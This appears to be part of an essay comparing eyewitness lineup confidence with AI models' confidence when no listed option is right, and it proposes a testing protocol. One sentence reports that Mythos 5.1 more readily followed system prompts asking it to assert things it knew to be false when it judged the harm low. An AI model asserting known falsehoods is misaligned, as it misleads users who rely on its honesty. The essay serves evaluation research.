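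Wagner then allowed a model to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to give at most half of the wrong answers it would otherwise have given to answerable ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the final test had only 16 right answers. Using only a confidence threshold kept five of them (31%), using a threshold for each measure kept 12 (75%), and combining both measures into one score kept 13. The experiment therefore supports using both measures, but one threshold can be enough if they are combined first.

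Much of the answerability score's success may also come from how the questions were worded. On SelfAware, the models' internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 to 0.99, but a program that looked only at which words each question contained reached 0.87. Wagner therefore used a second set, CREPE, in which all the questions came from the same internet forum and some rested on a false assumption. On CREPE, internal activity reached 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the words and 0.50 to 0.58 for confidence.

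Even this weaker signal improved the models' behaviour. When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the questions that had one, but also to 57% of those that didn't. Using the internal signal to decide which questions got that instruction changed the rates to 42% and 14%. d′ rose from 0.47 to 0.88, so the objections were better targeted as well as less frequent.

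A model may be certain of an answer even when the right option has been removed from the list. Asked "What is 6 × 7?", it may be certain that the answer is 42, and should doubt only whether the list contains 42. A score based only on whether the question can be answered might miss this problem, so a tester should directly measure the model's doubt about the list.

### How models compare with witnesses

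Courts should rely on a witness's first statement of confidence because later tests and remarks can change how confident the witness is. Within one conversation, a model's earlier picks remain in the text and may influence what it writes next, so the confidence recorded with its first answer is the best counterpart to the confidence that police should record. A tester can get a fresh first answer as often as needed by starting a new conversation.

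Praise makes mistaken witnesses much more confident, but no study appears to have measured how praise or pushback changes a model's confidence in an answer chosen from a list that lacks the right one. There is some reason to expect an effect, because if a model's factual claims can change under pressure, its stated confidence may change too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts asking it to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low.

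A tester could measure this more cleanly than psychologists can with witnesses, because every condition can start from the same answer. After a model makes a wrong pick, the tester can make three copies of the conversation and continue one with praise, one with disagreement and one with a neutral remark. The tester can then ask in each copy how sure the model was when it picked, and compare its reply with the confidence it stated at the time.

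A witness's confidence is less informative after a rejection than after a pick. The same may be true of models when they must recognise the answer. Suppose a model judges ten options separately and gives each a 2% chance of being right. If at most one can be right, the list has a 20% chance of containing the right answer, so the model should be 80% confident in rejecting the whole list. At 1% per option, it should be 90% confident. Confidence in a rejection therefore depends on small probabilities that testers seldom check closely. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, up to 8% of the options given less than a 10% chance of being right were right.

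This problem matters less when a model can work out the answer and see that it is not among the options. Testers should therefore report confidence in rejections separately for questions that require calculation and those that require recognition.

Witnesses often make confident mistakes when an innocent suspect looks like the culprit, and close distractors are the counterpart in AI tests. The decision models offer limited evidence of the same effect. Liquid d1 was 67% confident when it picked from a question's own wrong passages, compared with 49% for random passages. For Jev, the difference was only 3 points. The lists also differed in other ways, so similarity may not explain all of the difference in confidence.

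But the models were also 74% to 79% confident in random tools. A witness using an absolute standard should not be that sure of anyone in a lineup of six people who look nothing like the culprit. High confidence from a decision model may mean only that one bad option looks better than the rest, so testers can't assume it indicates a close match.

### When everyone agrees

If several witnesses independently identify the same suspect, their agreement is usually strong evidence of guilt. However, *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that this evidence can weaken as more witnesses agree, because perfect agreement may be a sign that something went wrong with the lineup.

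In their example, half of all suspects are guilty. In a fair lineup, each witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But one lineup in 100 is so biased that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty. The table shows the chance that the suspect is guilty when every witness picks him, calculated from these figures.

| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | If every lineup is fair | If one lineup in 100 is biased |
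|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 59% |

In a fair lineup, each witness has a 48% chance of missing a guilty suspect, so ten witnesses would all identify him only about once in 700 times. All ten would pick him 35% of the time if the lineup were biased. Bias therefore explains their agreement better than ten good memories do, and picks from a biased lineup don't indicate whether the suspect is guilty.

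The calculation assumes that a biased lineup affects every witness in the same way, which Gunn and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. It also assumes that witnesses often fail to recognise guilty suspects. If witnesses nearly always recognised them, ten matching identifications would be unsurprising, and adding witnesses would lower the probability of guilt much less.

Repeated answers from one model all depend on the same training, so they are weaker evidence than answers from independent witnesses. If the model has learned something false, every run may repeat it. Suppose a model always gives the right answer to 85 of 100 questions, always gives the same wrong answer to ten, and varies on the other five. When its answers to a question agree across many runs, they are right about 89% of the time (85 out of 95). Running the model a thousand times instead of ten would hardly change that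 figure, whereas each additional independent witness in a fair lineup would add evidence.

Agreement could be even more misleading when no option is right. A model that always picks the closest option will give the same wrong answer on every run. Even separate witnesses can pick the same wrong person, as many did with one filler in Wells's removal experiment.

A tester can treat disagreement between runs as a warning, even though agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right. If a model picks 36 in some runs and 48 in others, at least some of the picks must be wrong.

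### Testing confidence with and without the right answer

To settle whether a model's confidence indicates that the correct option is missing, a test should include each question both with and without that option. Half the questions should have distractors that closely resemble the correct answer, and half should have distractors that are easier to rule out. A specialist should check that every distractor is wrong.

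1. In a new conversation, ask the model to pick an option, answer "none of these is right" or answer "I don't know".
2. Ask how likely its answer is to be right, and then how likely the list is to contain the right answer. In half the conversations, ask about the list before asking for a pick, in case the order matters.
3. Record the option probabilities if they are available, and repeat each item in ten separate conversations to measure agreement.
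4. For each measure, draw one curve for answer-present items, showing the share of picks that are right at each level of confidence. For answer-absent items, draw a curve showing how often the model picks an option at each level.

The second curve has to show how often the model picks an option, because no option can be right. The table gives invented results for 1,000 questions in both forms.

| Confidence | Answer present: picks | Answer present: right picks | Answer absent: picks | Right if 50% lack an answer | Right if 10% lack an answer |
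|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 700 | 665 | 300 | 67% | 91% |
| 50–89% | 200 | 130 | 250 | 29% | 57% |

This model looks well calibrated on items that include the right answer, because 95% of its most confident picks are right, compared with 65% of its other picks. Its confidence also falls somewhat when the right answer is missing. But if half of all items lack a right answer, a third of its most confident picks are wrong. A single calibration curve for both kinds of item would hide that most of these errors come from items with no right answer, and the curve would change with the proportion of such items.

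To measure how well a model's confidence indicates whether the right option is missing, the tester should compare its confidence in right picks on questions that include the right option with its confidence in wrong picks on questions that don't. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right pick has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the area is close to 0.5, confidence doesn't help distinguish the two. If it is high, the tester can use some of the questions to set a minimum confidence for accepting a pick, then check on the rest how many wrong picks this prevents and how many right picks it loses.

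The tester should repeat this comparison using only questions that the model always answers correctly in their ordinary form, so that ignorance can't explain low confidence. The tester should also plot a separate curve for "None of these is right", showing how often that response is correct at each level of confidence.

In Luna and Martín-Luengo's robbery experiment, 28% of the single answers that students gave with complete confidence were to questions with no right option. A tester could calculate the same figure for a model and use the students' result as a rough human benchmark, although the students, unlike the model, had to mark an option every time.

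Testing strong models will require more than 1,000 answer-absent questions. A model that picks an option on 10% of them would give only about 100 wrong picks to analyse in a set of 1,000. If half of those picks were highly confident, the margin of error on that share would be about 10 percentage points. Running the same questions again would reduce that margin only slightly if the model kept making the same mistakes.
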